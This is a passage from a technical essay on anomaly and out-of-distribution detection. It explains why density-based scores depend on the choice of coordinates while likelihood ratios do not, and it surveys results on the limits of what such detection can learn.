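The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues has the same problem. With x², the gap between a reading's surprisal and the average surprisal is always 0.

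| Stored value | Density, first reading (x = 0.1) | Density, second reading (x = 0.9) | Typicality gap, first reading (bits) | Typicality gap, second reading (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.60 | 0.57 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 | 5.20 | 1.14 |

Le Lan and Dinh prove that the freedom is almost complete. Choose any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number. In one dimension, the new coordinate

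z = ∫ p(t)/s(t) dt, from 0 to x

has slope p/s, so the density of z is p/(p/s) = s. In several dimensions it is enough to stretch one coordinate in this way. Someone could therefore pick any region that holds less than half of the normal data, give it a density of 0.1 and everything else a density of 1, and make both Bishop's rule and the typicality test treat that region as the anomalous one.

This freedom remains in two or more dimensions even if the designer always converts the data to a standard Gaussian, as a normalising flow does. Le Lan and Dinh first change coordinates so that the data spread evenly, then draw a disc around one normal and one anomalous point. They rotate the inside of the disc by half a turn, with the rotation fading to zero at the edge, which swaps the two points but keeps the spread even. Undoing the first change restores the Gaussian, with the two points in each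 other's places. Two perfect flows can therefore rank the densities of the same two images in opposite orders.

Le Lan and Dinh conclude that density methods violate the principle that a detector with unlimited data should classify a reading the same way however it is encoded. The principle is reasonable because whether a reading is anomalous depends on what happened to the sensor.

### Why ratios survive

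A likelihood ratio satisfies this principle. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same slope, which cancels:

[q(x)/|du/dx|] / [p(x)/|du/dx|] = q(x)/p(x)

Suppose a broken sensor gives readings spread evenly over x, so q = 1. The ratio q/p is 5 for the first reading and 0.56 for the second. If we record x² instead of x, the broken sensor's density is 1/(2x) and the healthy sensor's is 1, which gives the same two ratios.

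Relative entropy is the average logarithm of this ratio, so D(Q||P) is also the same in both coordinates, at 0.44 bits. The average surprisal of the broken sensor's readings does change, from 0.44 bits with x to 0 with x², because their entropy falls from 0 to −0.44 bits. The limits on detection delay depend on relative entropy, so they hold in any coordinates.

Particle physicists face this problem when they search for collisions that known particles cannot explain. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022) compared three detectors on artificial events with two measurements each. Both measurements came from a Gaussian with mean 0 for ordinary events and mean 1 for anomalies. One detector was a flow, and another was an autoencoder, a network that compresses each event and flags those it reconstructs badly. The third was a classifier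 trained to distinguish ordinary events from a mixture with 10% anomalies, and its output estimates a likelihood ratio.

The flow, the autoencoder and the classifier all worked in the original coordinates. The flow and the autoencoder failed after a change of coordinates that made the distribution of ordinary events uniform. Both tended to discard the anomalies after another change that gave ordinary events their highest density where anomalies were common. The classifier did equally well in all three coordinate systems. For a single measurement, we can calculate that a density score has an AUROC of 0.64 in the original coordinates, 0.5 after the first change and about 0.25 after the second, while the likelihood ratio stays at 0.76.

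Linear changes, such as switching from seconds to milliseconds, preserve the ranking because they shift every surprisal by the same amount.

### The alternative behind each score

If q is constant, the ratio q/p ranks inputs exactly as surprisal does, so a threshold on density is a likelihood-ratio test against anomalies spread evenly over the chosen coordinates. This explains why the sensor's owner learns nothing from the density of x². Readings spread evenly over x² have density 2x in the original coordinate, just as healthy readings do, so the test compares two identical distributions. If a coordinate has no upper limit, no uniform distribution covers all of it, so the alternative can only be uniform over some very wide range.

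Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, extend this reading to other scores. They treat each one as a likelihood ratio with a stand-in for the unknown distribution of anomalies, and argue that the ratio is the principled method and not a patch for density. For a score S(x) in bits, such a stand-in is

R(x) = P(x) × 2^S(x) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The logarithm of R/P is then S minus a constant, so by the Neyman-Pearson lemma no other score is better at telling R from P. If S is surprisal, P × 2^S equals 1 for every outcome and R is uniform. If Z would be infinite, a bounded score with the same ranking can replace S.

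| Score | Implied alternative |
|---|---|
| Surprisal | All outcomes equally probable, or an even spread over the chosen coordinates |
| Perplexity, for prompts of equal length | Every token equally probable at every step |
| Typicality gap | Normal data reweighted towards surprisal far from the average |
| S-value | A process that always gives results at least as extreme as the one observed |
| Randomness deficiency, or surprisal minus file size | Outcomes with short programs or small files |
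| Ratio to a model of damaged data | Normal general features with scrambled detail |
| CUSUM | The fault that the operator specified |
| Generalised likelihood ratio, or G-test | Whichever distribution fits the recent data best |
| Bayes factor surprise | A world that has just changed and follows the starting belief |
| Entropy of the predicted label | Normal inputs reweighted towards uncertain labels |
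| Mahalanobis distance | Features that spread evenly in all directions |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | Features from one broad Gaussian fitted to all classes |

These alternatives are not unique, because doubling a score changes R but not the ranking. An alternative also may not resemble any real anomaly. Zhang and Wischik say they know of no work on what inputs from the label-entropy alternative would look like. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) describes the stand-in as a place for human, subjective understanding of the anomalies.

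Zhang and Wischik still consider low density a reasonable sign that a point is an outlier, though not that it came from another distribution. But Le Lan and Dinh's argument applies to outliers too, because the healthy sensor's least dense readings are near 0 when the density is computed over x and near 1 when it is computed over x⁴.

### Anomalies that a score cannot detect

Zhang and colleagues prove that no score for a single input, even one calculated with perfect knowledge of P, is guaranteed to beat random guessing against every possible source of anomalies. The proof assumes only that the score sometimes gives different inputs the same value. For any such score, there is a distribution Q, different from P, for which the detection rate equals the false-positive rate at every threshold.

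The proof moves probability between inputs with equal scores. In the request log, C and D both have a surprisal of 3 bits. Halving D's weight and then rescaling the pair to keep its total probability at 1/4 gives C a probability of 1/6 and D 1/12. If faulty requests follow this new distribution, their scores have the same distribution as those of healthy requests, so any threshold on surprisal flags both equally often.

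Zhang and colleagues also give a continuous example. They move points sampled from a standard two-dimensional Gaussian onto the diagonal line through the centre, keeping each point's distance from the centre. The points now form a line instead of a cloud, but their densities under the Gaussian have the same distribution as before, so surprisal and the typicality gap both have an AUROC of 0.5.

The proof doesn't cover scores that give every input a different value, but these can fail too. Suppose the anomalies have the same distribution as the lowest-scoring half of normal data. A random anomaly can outscore a random normal case only if the normal case is also in that half, and then it does so half the time. The AUROC is therefore 0.25 for any such score. Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off in practice, where feature directions that helped detect one kind of anomaly made others harder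 to detect.

The proposition applies to judging one input at a time. If requests are independent and a fault persists, a long enough batch will reveal any change in the four probabilities, because the observed frequencies settle near the new ones. But this also relies on an assumption about the fault, that it persists and changes the frequencies. A fault that changed only the order of the requests would go unnoticed.

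As in the one-dimensional example, a worse density model can detect anomalies better than a perfect one on images. Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow model as the true source of normal images, so they knew the source's density exactly. They trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 images it generated. The smaller model was a worse density model, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but it detected photographs of celebrities with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density.

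### Learning where normal data end

Both the Gaussian and the Glow examples involve anomalies that the normal source could also have produced. Zhang and colleagues think this is unrealistic for images of different things, so they attribute the failures on house numbers to estimation error. They add that a density of zero stays zero in any coordinate system, so changing coordinates cannot hide anomalies that occur only where normal data never do. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that normal and anomalous images are completely separate, because even slight Gaussian noise in the photographs would give every possible image a positive density.

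Even when normal and anomalous data are completely separate, a detector has to learn from a finite sample where the normal data end. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study when this is possible. For separate regions and fully connected neural networks, they find that detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are 2^24,576 possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so the result is of little practical help. They conclude that no one should expect a single algorithm to work in every setting.

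Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are somewhat more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They distinguish uniform from non-uniform learning. In uniform learning, one sample size is enough to achieve the desired accuracy for every allowed pair of normal and anomalous distributions. In non-uniform learning, the algorithm always reaches that accuracy with enough data, but the amount it needs depends on the pair.

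| What the designer knows | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| The normal and anomalous regions do not overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| They are more than a known distance apart | Possible | Possible if the normal region has a known maximum width |
| They do not overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | Possible | Possible if the normal region has a known maximum width |
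| They do not overlap, and the normal region is convex (in two or more dimensions) | Impossible | Impossible |
| The same, and the normal data have a density | Possible | Impossible |

The first row holds because anomalies can fall in a gap in the normal data that is too small to detect. Suppose normal data are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, except perhaps for a tiny gap, and all anomalies fall on one point inside it. A sample of reasonable size won't show whether the gap exists or where it is. Let α be the share of inputs that are anomalies, and suppose the detector accepts a typical point with probability a. Its error rate can be as high as αa if there is a gap, and is (1 − α)(1 − a) if there is none. The two are equal when a = 1 − α, and any other choice raises one of them, so the worst-case error is at least α(1 − α). If 10% of inputs are anomalies, this minimum is 9%, only slightly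 below the 10% error of a detector that never raises an alarm.

The same construction disproved a conjecture made in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022). The conjecture was that detection is learnable whenever a perfect detector exists within a class simple enough for ordinary supervised learning. Here the class is very simple, since each detector in it accepts the whole interval except for one point.

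If the normal and anomalous regions are known to be at least τ apart, no anomaly can lie within τ of a normal example, so a detector can safely accept a ball of radius τ around each one. As examples accumulate, the balls cover nearly all the normal data. If the normal region also has a known maximum width, a fixed number of small balls can cover it, which limits the number of examples needed. Otherwise, the normal data may form any number of distant clusters. Suppose there are 3N clusters, of which 2N are normal and N are anomalous. After N examples, at least half of the normal clusters remain unseen, and the detector cannot distinguish them from the anomalous ones.

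Assuming smoothness has a similar effect. If the density of normal data can change only gradually, it must fall towards zero before it reaches the anomalies, so accepting only regions of high estimated density is safe. Bishop's rule works under this condition. If instead the density of anomalies is smooth, few anomalies can lie very close to a normal example, so accepting small balls around the normal examples works again.

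If the normal region is convex, it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so a detector can accept everything between the examples it has seen. This fails if nearly all the normal data lie on the edge of a circle, because the shape formed by joining any finite set of points on the edge contains no other points of the edge. If the normal data have a density, the edge has probability 0 and the method works with enough examples. But the data can still be concentrated in a very thin band near the edge, so no single sample size is enough for every density.

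Distance, smoothness and convexity depend on the coordinates, and non-overlap, which doesn't, is too weak on its own. An operator also can't verify the distance to anomalies, or their smoothness, from normal data alone. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do better in practice because their theorems cover the worst possible pair of distributions, whereas nobody chooses real benchmarks to defeat a particular algorithm.

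### Knowledge in the choice of coordinates

People rarely choose coordinates at random, so it may be sensible to guess that anomalies are spread evenly over natural ones. If response times range from 0.01 to 100 seconds, an even spread over seconds puts 90% of anomalies above 10 seconds and 1% below one second. An even spread over the logarithm of the time puts 25% above 10 seconds and 50% below one second. If overloads tend to multiply response times by some factor, an engineer has good reason to use the logarithm, but is then relying on knowledge about faults.

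Such knowledge probably helps explain why likelihood works well on tables, whose columns people chose for their meaning. Kasieczka and colleagues likewise found that changing coordinates had a smaller, though still noticeable, effect on realistic collider measurements than on their artificial data. They add that good coordinates can help even likelihood-ratio methods in practice, because networks learn more easily from them.

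Pixel values are less reassuring. Le Lan and Dinh note that manufacturers tuned film and sensors to give a good reproduction of a reference photograph, the "Shirley card". That aim is reasonable for a camera but has little to do with finding anomalies.

### Which events to count

Discrete data have no slope to divide by, and renaming the request types does not change their probabilities, but surprisal still depends on which events are counted separately. Suppose the log also records which of eight equally busy servers handled each A request. Each kind of A now has probability 1/16 and a surprisal of 4 bits, so every A looks more anomalous than a C, which still has 3 bits. A likelihood ratio avoids this problem if the fault affects all servers alike, because the factor of 1/8 appears in both probabilities and cancels. Language models involve similar choices, such as how to divide text into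 tokens.

Le Lan and Dinh illustrate the problem with a picture in which about one pixel in 1,000 is white and nearly all the others are one of about 1,000 almost black shades. A viewer immediately notices the white pixels, but each dark shade is about as rare as white, so white's surprisal does not stand out. Only a slightly lighter dark grey, which has a probability of one in 10,000, has a distinctly higher surprisal. If we count all the almost black shades as one event, white has a surprisal of about 10 bits and black almost none.

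### How far a broad alternative can go

An operator need not know the exact distribution of the anomalies. As with the gambler's bets, a substitute distribution gains evidence on average whenever it fits the anomalies better than the normal model does. In the request log, a mixture of all possible distributions could detect any lasting change in the four probabilities, with a modest loss of evidence compared with knowing the new probabilities in advance.

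Images allow far more kinds of change, so no stand-in can cover them all as efficiently. Zhang and Wischik report that a large collection of varied photographs works better as a stand-in than altered copies of normal images. They suspect this is because the collection resembles the test anomalies, and they leave open how well such a stand-in would work on other kinds of image.

Kasieczka and colleagues' classifier learns its alternative from a mixture that already contains the anomalies. It therefore doesn't require a guess about what they look like, but the mixture must contain enough of them. When anomalies are very rare, a density score may do better if they fall where normal data are sparse.
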